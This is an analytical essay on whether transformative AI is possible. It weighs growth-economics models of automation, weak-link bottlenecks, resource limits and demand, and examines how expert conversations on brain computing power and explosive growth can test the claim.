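Here *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, *A* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose *s* is 25% and *d* is 5%. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, so a unit of capital, with people's help, produces about 0.29 units a year. If a unit of capital produced no more than that in an economy run entirely by machines, the economy would grow at about 2% a year, no faster than today. With *A* at 1 it would grow at 20%, and with *A* at 1.4 it would grow at 30%. Full automation would therefore lead to explosive growth only if the machines were also cheap relative to what they produce.

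Such machines might transform the economy. If one $30,000 chip could do a $25-an-hour worker's job around the clock, its work would be worth about $219,000 a year, or about seven times the chip's price. That ratio leaves out the cost of the data centre and would fall as more chips competed to do the same work, but it starts well above 1.4.

Davidson argues that this would restore an older pattern. For most of the last 10,000 years, people who produced more food could raise more children, so labour could accumulate along with capital and technology, and growth accelerated. During the demographic transition, richer families began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer produced extra workers. If machines replaced workers, an economy could accumulate labour again.

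In the same models, high costs would delay such growth but not prevent it. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all work at *some* cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. A machine that costs a hundred times as much as a worker would become competitive after about 230 years of wage growth at 2% a year, even if engineers never made it any cheaper. This assumes that wages would keep rising for that long. Such a long delay makes the argument of little use for forecasting, but it still bears on whether transformative AI is possible in principle.

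### Natural resources

Investment does not multiply land, minerals or energy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observes that even a century of ordinary growth would make the world economy about thirty times larger, and that there are not enough resources of the kinds we now use to support an economy that size.

Trammell and Korinek think resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. In their model with a fixed resource, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. With progress of 1% a year and a capital share of a third, the economy grows at 1.5% a year. If machines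 replace labour and resources still earn 5% of income, the capital share rises to 95% and growth to 20%.

Those figures depend on the resource share staying at 5%. If resources became scarce enough to take a much larger share, growth would slow, and growth with fixed resources and fixed technology presumably cannot continue forever. Fixed resources therefore limit how long explosive growth could last, but even ten years at 30% would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

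### When machines also do the research

So far, technology has improved at a steady rate. If machines can do research too, growth may accelerate, because better technology produces more output, and more output pays for more research. But new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which works against this acceleration.

Trammell and Korinek build on a model from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to give a condition for which force is stronger. Suppose technology improves by 1%.

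1. Output rises by 1%, which leads to more investment, which raises output further. The total rise is 1/(1 − α)%, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.
2. The economy can now afford that much more machine research. The pace of progress rises by ξ/(1 − α)%, where ξ is the percentage gain in pace from 1% more research capital.
3. Ideas are now harder to find, which slows progress by β%.

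Growth keeps accelerating if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that research effort counts for about a third as much as the growing difficulty of ideas. If machines do all the research, the condition requires α to be above two thirds. α is now between a third and two fifths, so automating research alone would not make growth accelerate indefinitely. Automating production raises α. If machines replace labour entirely, α is close to 1 and the condition holds easily, even if natural resources account for 5% of income.

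The ratio of a third is an average across the economy. It may be higher for the research that matters most here, at about 5 in semiconductors and above 1 in AI software, although neither figure accounts for help from other industries. At such values, automated research alone could drive explosive growth.

Research effort could also rise suddenly. If software were as capable and efficient as a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock had been doubling about every ten months.

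When the condition holds, the equations predict infinite output within a finite time. No real economy will do that, so the sensible reading is that growth would speed up until something the equations leave out stopped it.

### Why the last tasks matter so much

These results assume that machines do nearly everything. Aghion and colleagues also model an economy in which some tasks still need people. They describe production as having "weak links", which means that an unlimited supply of one service, such as legal advice, cannot make up for a lack of another, such as nursing.

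How badly the weak links hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. At an elasticity of one half, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, total output compared with today is

*Y* = 1 ÷ (*b*/*X* + (1 − *b*)/*Z*)

Here *b* is the share of tasks that machines have taken over, *X* is the output of those tasks compared with today, and *Z* is the same measure for the remaining tasks. Suppose that machines take over half the tasks and produce an unlimited amount, while the other half stays as it is. Then *b*/*X* falls to zero, *Z* is 1, and *Y* is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so total output only doubles. If machines take over nine tenths of tasks instead, total output rises tenfold.

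| Share of tasks automated | Total output if automated tasks produce 10 times as much | Total output if automated tasks produce an unlimited amount | The same, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column starts from an economy in which people do all the tasks. When machines take over nine tenths of the tasks, ten times as many people are available for each remaining one, so the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. This assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks. An accountant might have to become a nurse, for example, which may take years or never happen.

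The ceiling doubles every time the unautomated share of tasks halves. Going from 98% automation to 99% therefore doubles it, just as going from nothing to 50% does. If every task is automated, the ceiling disappears. The models of two researchers who expect AI to do 90% and 100% of human work can therefore imply very different futures, even though their forecasts seem close.

Spending also shifts towards whatever machines cannot do, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the first row of the table, when automated tasks produce ten times as much, they become so cheap that 91% of spending goes to the half that are not automated. The economist Diane Coyle gives historical examples in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Buying an hour of good reading light took about three hours of work in the mid-19th century and less than half a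 second by the late 20th. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP. She expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way.

The results are very sensitive to the elasticity, which is uncertain. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. With half of tasks automated and the output of the rest fixed, the ceiling is 1.26 at an elasticity of a quarter, 2 at a half and 16 at 0.8. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a recent model by Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That model sets the elasticity at 1, so the tasks that are not automated cannot cap output. The low threshold is much less persuasive if the true value is a half.

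Weak links also help explain why two centuries of automation have produced steady growth. Aghion and colleagues show that growth is constant if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At an elasticity of one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of about 2%, if investment keeps up. Growth of 30% would require automating about 12% of them a year. So even partial automation can produce a surge in growth if it happens quickly, as Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out. A tenfold rise in output over fifty years is growth of 4.7% a year, but over ten years it is 26%.

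AI that did only desk work would raise output by much less than average income has risen since 1800. Korinek and colleagues classify 62% of American workers as being in cognitive occupations. In a simple calculation, automating that share of tasks and nothing else would raise output to at most 2.7 times its current level, or about seven times if everyone moved to the remaining work. For economic growth to match the rise since 1800, AI would also have to automate physical work, perhaps by designing the robots, or discover technologies that make physical work much more productive.

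Some tasks might remain even then, because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek list Korinek's candidates, which include childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy, output could still rise twentyfold, or up to four hundredfold if people moved into them. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to doubt that partial automation would be enough, but they cast much less doubt on nearly complete automation.

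### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that growth theory allows AI to cause a growth explosion, and show that a slightly extended undergraduate model can produce one. They are also "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do. But they think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth to come that soon, they say, five assumptions must all hold:

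- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their spending to messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

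Their objection is about speed. They decline to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100, and nothing on their list is a law of economics. They have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year up to 2033.

The list is probably too demanding in one respect, because double-digit growth does not require explosive progress in research. Such progress would help, but in the model of an all-machine economy, growth can reach 20% or 30% with no improvement in technology if machines are productive enough for their price. The assumption about automation is harder to avoid, since every route to double-digit growth through replacing labour requires machines to take over a great deal of work quickly.

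### How one scenario reaches 15%

The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, in which American GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030, shows how much has to happen. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company, published it. The scenario makes these assumptions about AI at the start of 2030:

- It can affect 50% of the tasks people do, up from 14% in mid-2026.
- People use it for 60% of the occasions on which those tasks arise, up from 10%.
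- It more than doubles productivity where they use it.
- In 90% of those cases it does the task outright instead of helping a worker.
- It creates no new tasks for people.

Multiplying the first two figures gives the share of work done with AI, which rises about twentyfold in three and a half years, from 1.4% to 30%. Historically, new technologies have spread much more slowly, though people have adopted chatbots unusually fast.

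Research contributes almost nothing to growth in this scenario. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because the model ties research spending to GDP and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since the model leaves out some ways AI research could speed up AI itself. Growth still reaches 15%, and Moll and Imas would lose their bet if the scenario came true. The result supports the view that explosive research is not strictly necessary for double-digit growth.

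The result depends more on how easily the economy can add capital. In the main version, GDP in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI. The gain is 21% if capital responds sluggishly and 43% if investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return.

Growth of 15% also depends on the transition, when machines are quickly taking over cognitive work, and the amount of that work is limited. Sustaining that growth afterwards would require robots, continued large gains in what AI can do, or faster invention. The model stops at 2030 mostly because it leaves out robotics. It also leaves out weak consumer demand and catastrophic risks, so it includes two of Moll and Imas's assumptions without testing them.

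### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Korinek's team all multiply similar quantities but get different results because they use different inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Extreme scenario |
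|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use it | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

(The extreme scenario's cost saving enters the calculation as a logarithm, 0.80. Multiplying its inputs gives 14.4%, and the full model gives 13.4%.)

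Acemoglu's figures describe AI that does a small part of people's work and saves about a quarter of the cost when it does, not machines that could replace people at most jobs. His formula is also unsuited to that case, because it is an approximation meant for small changes. Even if AI could affect every task, firms used it everywhere and it cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a one-off gain of 53.5%, so no inputs could make it produce a gain on the scale of an industrial revolution. His estimate is evidence against rapid change over a decade, but it has little bearing on what more capable machines could do.

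Growth statistics so far fit his view better than the extreme scenario. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported. Adding the rise in share prices brought the figure to about 0.6%. Both effects come from spending, though Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly. He calls the signs debatable and not large. Trammell and Korinek likewise report no sign yet of accelerating growth, but add that economic data would give little warning if automated research set it off. The extreme scenario would also be hard to detect early, because it barely differs from the modest one before 2027.

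### Experiments that take time

Research also has weak links. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summaries, someone still has to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. If the two steps have equal shares, research output at most doubles, by the calculation above.

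Benjamin Jones, who co-developed the weak-link model, praises Davidson's report as balanced in his *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, but his later work for the Stanford conference stresses the limits set by physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption. These limits matter more in some fields than in others. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios by Imas and co-authors in which AI that does all the nonphysical work doubles scientific output in some fields and raises it fifteenfold in computer science and statistics.

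Some experiments also have to follow one another. If a drug trial requires five years of observation, adding a million researchers will not shorten it, and the next trial may depend on its result. Trammell and Korinek show that if research is limited in this way, the rate of progress approaches a maximum as the number of machine researchers grows. They add that very fast innovation could discourage investment, because each new product would soon lose its market to a better one.

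Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a weak-link model to the history of American automation. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people, so the gains from automation come mainly from moving work to whatever improves fastest. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), output in their model is only 4% higher by 2040, and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

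Even this model, one of the most cautious, eventually produces explosive growth. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Charles Jones as writing that replacing all labour in both production and research leads to increasing returns. Limits on research are therefore mainly an objection to how quickly explosive growth could arrive. They would count against its possibility only if some essential experiment could never be made faster and growth had no other source, but automated production is another source.

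### Who would buy the output?

Growth models usually assume that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, questions this. Large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, and the consumer market might become too small to reward further innovation. Together with BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same author's simulations, and with work by Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, the argument runs:

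1. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who save more of it.
2. Consumer spending falls behind what the economy could produce.
3. Firms expect a smaller market and decide that automating the next task would not pay.
4. Productivity stops rising, although the technology would allow it to rise further.

The extreme scenario closely matches the first step because workers' total income barely rises, while capital owners' income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce the slump that might follow.

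Demand for machines could replace some of the missing consumer demand, because owners can invest their savings in building more of them. But investors pay for machines because they expect someone to want what the machines will eventually produce, so building more machines cannot keep investors confident indefinitely unless owners or governments spend more.

Governments could prevent such a slump. Fornaro and Wolf find that looser monetary policy can turn it into a boom, though with some drawbacks in the short run, when AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. A government could also tax the owners of capital and give the money to people who would spend it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas concluded from several models that AI would probably not shrink the economy, because this requires extreme assumptions, but that weak demand could push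 growth towards the lower end of forecasts. The risk of weak demand therefore makes explosive growth less likely but not impossible, and how much less likely depends largely on policy.

### What the objections leave standing

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the pace of automation. They concluded that none decisively rules it out. They also reported that growth models often predict explosive growth by default when AI can replace people at most or all tasks, with or without increasing returns to scale.

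"Does not decisively rule out" is a low standard. It is enough to support a claim that explosive growth is possible, but it is much weaker support for a claim that such growth is likely. Governments could prevent explosive growth altogether if enough of them banned the machines or kept them out of most jobs, though they could later reverse that decision. The pace of automation affects when explosive growth would begin. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share many simplifications and economists designed them to explain growth of about 2%.

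In the debate that Asterisk published, Besiroglu points out that growth has accelerated before, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Those countries could copy existing technology, so their record shows that a society can build factories, roads and cities that fast, but not that it can invent that fast. Their growth was also well below 30%. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model called GATE, which tries to combine both sides' assumptions. Growth surged in the model more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

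### Transformation without explosive growth

Karnofsky's definition also covers AI that develops one decisive technology, and AI that changes the world through surveillance or weapons. Only some of the objections to explosive growth apply to these cases.

A technology can change civilisation while remaining a tiny part of the economy, so its share of output can be a poor measure of its importance. Coyle notes that a scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript, and that Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. She says the consequences of printing included the wars of religion, the Scientific Revolution and mass literacy, yet printing is only 0.5% of British GDP today.

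An AI that made one such invention would not need to automate the economy or find mass demand for its labour. It would still have to wait for experiments and pick the right target, and the weak-link calculation suggests that some popular candidates are less promising than they sound. If all natural resources, including energy, make up 5% of the economy, making them unlimited and free would raise output by only about 5%. Very cheap energy would be transformative only if it made new activities possible, which the calculation leaves out because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Radically better manufacturing, or a way to improve the human brain, would affect a much larger part of what people do.

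A government can pay for surveillance out of taxes, so surveillance does not depend on consumers. Its main limit is enforcement. Automated listening would therefore help a state much less if it were short of police than if it had plenty of police but too few people to listen to recordings. A state short of police would need fewer arrests, however, if people who knew they were being watched began to censor themselves. Whether automated surveillance would rival the industrial revolution depends on how many countries it reached and how long it lasted.

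Military power, unlike economic output, matters mainly in comparison with a rival's. Doubling the world's output would be a small change compared with the industrial revolution, but doubling one country's military strength might let it dominate the others. AI could therefore transform society through military power even if its effect on economic growth were limited. But rivals with similar AI would cancel much of the advantage, and weapons would still need factories, fuel and people or robots to maintain them.

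AI could also transform the world by damaging it. Moll and Imas list destructive cyber incidents as a reason to expect slower growth, and Trammell and Korinek write that a catastrophe ending all economic activity would be perhaps the most extreme economic transformation. Such events would make 30% growth less likely, but a large enough disaster would still be transformative by Karnofsky's definition.

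## How can conversations with experts test the claim?

Nobody is an expert on every part of the claim that transformative AI is possible. A logician can judge the argument from Gödel's theorem but may know nothing about how much energy synapses use, and a growth economist usually has to rely on others to judge what machines could do. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky says his organisation's forecasts drew on subjects including AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability, growth economics and history. He concluded that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive, and the same is true of whether it can arrive at all.

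AI researchers know part of the subject very well, but building a system is a different skill from predicting its effects on the world. Karnofsky compared relying on AI researchers alone to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. An investigator without technical training therefore has to divide the claim into parts and ask people who have studied each one. Conversation suits this better than a questionnaire because the investigator can ask for reasons and find out whether an objection applies to every possible machine or only to today's machines.

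### A procedure

1. Split the claim into statements narrow enough for one field to judge.
2. Before talking to anyone, write down what answer would count against each statement. Otherwise it is easy to read almost any answer as support.
3. Ask each expert for the strongest obstacle they know of, not for a date. A date mixes what the expert knows with guesses about funding, politics and other people's research. Another expert can examine an obstacle.
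4. Ask what the obstacle rules out: any machine, any digital computer, or only present methods.
5. Write up the conversation, let the expert correct the notes, and publish them if the expert agrees.
6. Put the objection to another expert who is likely to disagree, then take the reply back to the first.

| Part of the claim | Whom to ask | What to ask | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
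| A computer could do what a mind does | Logicians, computer scientists | Is there work that people do and no program could? | A proof whose assumptions hold for real, fallible people |
| Engineers could find the program | Machine-learning and complexity researchers | What would defeat every method of finding it? | A proof of difficulty that applies to human abilities in particular |
| The program would not need too much computing | Neuroscientists | Which details of a cell affect how well the brain performs? | Evidence that single neurons do far more useful work than simple models allow |
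| Hardware could supply that much computing cheaply | Physicists, chip engineers | What limits the computing a device can do with a given amount of energy? | A reason why no manufactured device could come near the brain's efficiency |
| The result would transform the world | Economists | What would stay scarce if machines did all this work? | An essential task that machines could never do or speed up |

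The sixth step sometimes happens in print, as when Guerzhoy found the gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof that learning human behaviour is intractable. A non-specialist who read only the proof would have had little chance of noticing it.

Karnofsky and his colleagues began by talking to AI researchers and economists, but they had only vague versions of the arguments, so no one had a fair chance to refute them. They then wrote detailed reports and commissioned outside experts to review them.

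### Three friends and a list of problems

Karnofsky based his 2016 forecast of transformative AI on a large number of undocumented conversations. The advisers he talked to most were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early-career AI researchers and close friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and the effective altruism movement.

They and three other early-career researchers drew up a list of core open problems, which were kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. Karnofsky came away from these discussions thinking that the list was not clearly very long, that many of the problems might share solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could point to several difficult steps, some involving slow experiments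 and regulators.

Listing obstacles was a good way to use the advisers' knowledge, because Karnofsky found that his own ideas about what would be hard for a machine, such as creativity, were far behind theirs. He also said that a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower odds from the advisers, would have led him to a much lower estimate. Later dates in expert surveys, or evidence that computers were still decades away from the brain's processing power, would have changed his mind to a lesser extent. But he published these conditions alongside his conclusion, so a reader cannot tell whether he had settled on them beforehand.

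A reader also can't check what the advisers said. The six researchers worked on the list together, so their agreement counts for less than six separate opinions would. Karnofsky acknowledged that his friends were not a representative sample, but he defended relying on them by arguing that few researchers would spend months on speculative work that was unlikely to help their careers. He also discussed his conclusions with many other researchers and saw few signs that they found his view clearly unreasonable. But those talks were confidential and often short, and a busy person may be too polite to challenge a strange claim.

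### How much biological detail does a model of the brain need?

Three years later, Carlsmith left a much better record of his research on the brain's computing power. He had trained as a philosopher and depended heavily on specialists. He thanked 25 outside experts in neuroscience and eight in other fields by name, and six more neuroscientists read a later draft anonymously. He wrote notes on conversations, asked the experts to approve them, and published them. He admitted that he had given weight to intuitions and to facts he had not checked, but readers can often trace these to a particular person.

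Five of these conversations deal with one question, which is how much of a brain cell's biology a model has to include.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford's neuroscience institute, doubted that the question had a single answer. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, she argued that the brain's computations have no single correct description. Many models could each reproduce some of the brain's behaviour within some margin of error, so an investigator must first say which behaviour matters. She also warned that brains make use of their own chemistry, whereas engineers design transistors so that most of what happens inside them doesn't affect the output. Simulating the protein interactions that occur naturally in a cell can take a great deal of computing. Despite much effort, researchers still could not model the behaviour of the bacterium *E. coli*.

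Cao's main objection was that nobody had a principled way to identify the processes that matter for a given set of tasks. She thought a model with only those processes might need little compute to run.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, offered several estimates and stressed how far apart they were. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* records the simplest one:

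10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses each × 10 spikes a second = 10¹⁵ multiplications a second

This assumes that a neuron only weights its inputs and adds them up. If a neuron is instead equivalent to a small three-layer network that trains itself, the figure rises by a factor of about 10⁵, to 10²⁰. Kording's hunch was that predicting when a neuron fires would require dividing it into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces, each about a hundredth of a millimetre long.

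To learn, the brain needs a signal for how each synapse should change to improve the neuron's firing. Kording made the unusual argument that the same signal could also adjust the cell's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane, without extra work. He therefore suspected that the brain tunes both. Ion channels greatly outnumber synapses and affect how inputs combine, so a neuron tuned this way could do much more than add up its inputs. He acknowledged that current techniques are very bad at measuring such changes.

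Simulating every neuron as 100 to 1,000 pieces would take about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s if each piece needed as much computing as a whole neuron does in the Hodgkin–Huxley model. That is close to his high estimate, which he reached by a different method.

The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter, of Maynooth University, began by saying that "the truth is: we don't know", according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*. He still thought it fairly reasonable to allow 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, and to double the total for learning. He even called 100 full-precision operations pessimistic, because a synapse probably stores very little information. He expected computing when neurons fire to add a negligible amount by comparison, because there are far fewer neurons than synapses.

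Adam Marblestone, then at the AI company Google DeepMind, said his best guess was 10 to 100 operations per spike. He could imagine a synapse with dozens of internal states that responded to recent spikes and the chemicals around it. But he thought thousands of operations would be very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he cited a small group of neurons that produces rhythms in crabs and their relatives. Standard models explain the rhythms well, and the complicated chemistry seems mainly to keep the circuit working. He thought the same might be true of the whole brain.

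Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, reasoned from the brain's communication and energy use. He estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons, while a leading AI chip of the time moved about 10¹² to and from its memory. From that comparison alone, one might guess that the brain computes about as much as the chip or less, and the chip performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He based an upper limit on energy. Carlsmith had estimated that the brain uses at most 10²⁰ molecules a second of ATP, which carries energy in cells. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the equivalent of one floating point operation. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records him as very confident, on this basis, that 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

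The table converts the answers into FLOP/s, using Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second for Pearlmutter and Marblestone.

| Expert | Answer | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cao | Depends on which behaviour matters | No figure |
| Kording | Neurons may be simple, but he suspects they are not | 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ |
| Pearlmutter | 100 operations per spike, doubled for learning | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁷ |
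| Marblestone | 10 to 100 operations per spike | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| Christiano | The brain's communication and energy use limit its computing | About 10¹⁴ from communication, at most 10²⁰ from energy |

The main disagreement is about how much computing happens inside a neuron. Carlsmith asked Pearlmutter and Marblestone about the argument that the tree shape of a neuron's branches limits how much computing they can add. Pearlmutter agreed and expected the branches to add only a small constant factor. Marblestone found the argument consistent with his own view but wanted a more precise version. He also said it might conflict with the finding by Beniaguev and colleagues that imitating one simulated neuron took a seven-layer network.

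The notes do not record anyone putting the tree argument to Kording, or Kording's argument about ion channels to Pearlmutter, who spoke to Carlsmith only twelve days after Kording did. This was a missed opportunity, because Pearlmutter could have said whether hundreds of separately tuned pieces would still add only a small factor, and Kording whether the tree structure meant those pieces would take little compute to simulate.

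Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a single cortical neuron could classify handwritten digits, and Christiano was very sceptical that it could. If someone taught a living neuron to do this, Christiano's position would look much weaker and Kording's suspicion much stronger. An investigator who cannot judge the biology can still understand what that result would mean.

No estimate in the table exceeds about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. None of the five experts named anything in the brain that a computer could never reproduce, although Carlsmith asked them how much computing would be enough, not whether any amount would be. The claim about cost is much less settled, since Kording's range runs from $3 to $300,000 an hour at recent chip prices.

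Averaging these answers, or counting how many experts favour 100 operations, would be a mistake because the answers may not be independent. Marblestone described his upper figure as comparable to one Sarpeshkar had published, and Pearlmutter seems to have been reacting to a number Carlsmith suggested. A non-specialist would do better to keep the whole range and watch for new evidence about single neurons.

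### Economists answer a report

Davidson (2021) asked economists to respond in writing to his work on explosive growth. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he thanks four economists for comments and six other people for reviewing drafts in depth. He published reviews with his replies and marked some of the changes he made because of the reviews.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek called the paper inspiring but questioned how it framed world output. His review led Davidson to distinguish output that people consume from output that AI systems and robots consume. Davidson thought the second kind could grow by 30% a year for longer, since it doesn't depend on what people want to buy.

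Benjamin Jones thought growth of 30% "very unlikely", though he declined to give a probability. His exchange with Davidson is useful to a non-specialist because both men conceded points.

Davidson argued that growth might rise tenfold again. Jones first objected that past multiples depend heavily on the starting point. Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument, but added that an economist in 1600 who looked only at past rises in percentage points could have wrongly dismissed the possibility of 3% growth.

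Jones then noted that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, while Americans today are only about 100 times above the level at which people starve. He thought this would take ten times all the productivity gains in human history. Davidson answered that much early progress had increased the number of people instead of their incomes, and that ten years at 30% would match only the past century's progress. Jones granted that his comparison might be overstated and that a decade of such growth seemed more plausible. He still found sustained growth at 30% very extreme, since a century of it would multiply income 250 billion times. They therefore disagreed partly about how long the growth would last.

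They also disagreed about bottlenecks. Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple, using what he understood to be a standard value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people substitute one thing for another. In the weak-link formula, Davidson's answer corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds and Jones's to about 0.37. A non-specialist can't settle which is right, but can ask other economists which elasticity is more realistic, a much narrower question than whether AI will transform the economy.

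Jones also raised some objections that would be hard to find in a formula. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and might make the traffic worse. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to choose between its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one. He also expected doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist machines that threatened their jobs. Davidson agreed that resistance could delay growth significantly. But he thought that if even one region let machines automate its economy, others would copy it or that region would come to dominate world output.

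None of this is a claim that explosive growth is impossible. In a later online discussion, Davidson agreed that two of his reviewers gave it a much lower probability than his own, which was at least 10% for this century. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* calls his conclusion a "startling prediction" that growth could reach 30%. Someone who read only that description could easily miss how uncertain Davidson was.

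Written reviews give experts time to calculate, and the author cannot steer them with follow-up questions. Epoch AI, a research group, used a structured form for reviews of its growth model, GATE. The economist Ben Golub praised the model's combination of AI engineering and growth economics in response to a prompt about strengths. Using the same prompts makes reviews easier to compare, but the form should also include a prompt about the flaw most likely to invalidate the argument.

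### Asking many people a broad question

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed many more people but asked each about a much wider range of topics. *Interviews*, the project's website, reports 97 conversations with AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Eighty-three of the 97 agreed to share anonymous transcripts. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which introduces the first eleven, describes paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes with people Gates had recruited by cold email.

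Gates asked whether machines would ever be able to replace humans in all current jobs, including those of chief executive and scientist, and if so when. During the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees said that this would happen and 30 said that it would not, with some counted in both groups because they changed their answer. Those who thought it would never happen most often said that they couldn't see it coming from current progress in AI. That is an objection to present methods, and it leaves open whether some other method could succeed.

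In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist says that general AI is very unlikely with existing technology and more than 50 years away. Asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, the researcher did not know but hoped it would be sooner. On a questionnaire, this person might have looked like a firm sceptic. But when questioned further, the researcher described several things that were missing, none of which is impossible in principle: hardware built more like networks of neurons, agents with bodies that learn as they perceive, and a better understanding of what trained networks are doing.

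Gates then pointed out that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind had achieved surprising results without such understanding. The neuroscientist conceded that this might continue but remained sceptical, and admitted that preferring a different kind of research might be biasing their answer. AI systems have improved enormously since then while remaining poorly understood, so that objection is now much weaker.

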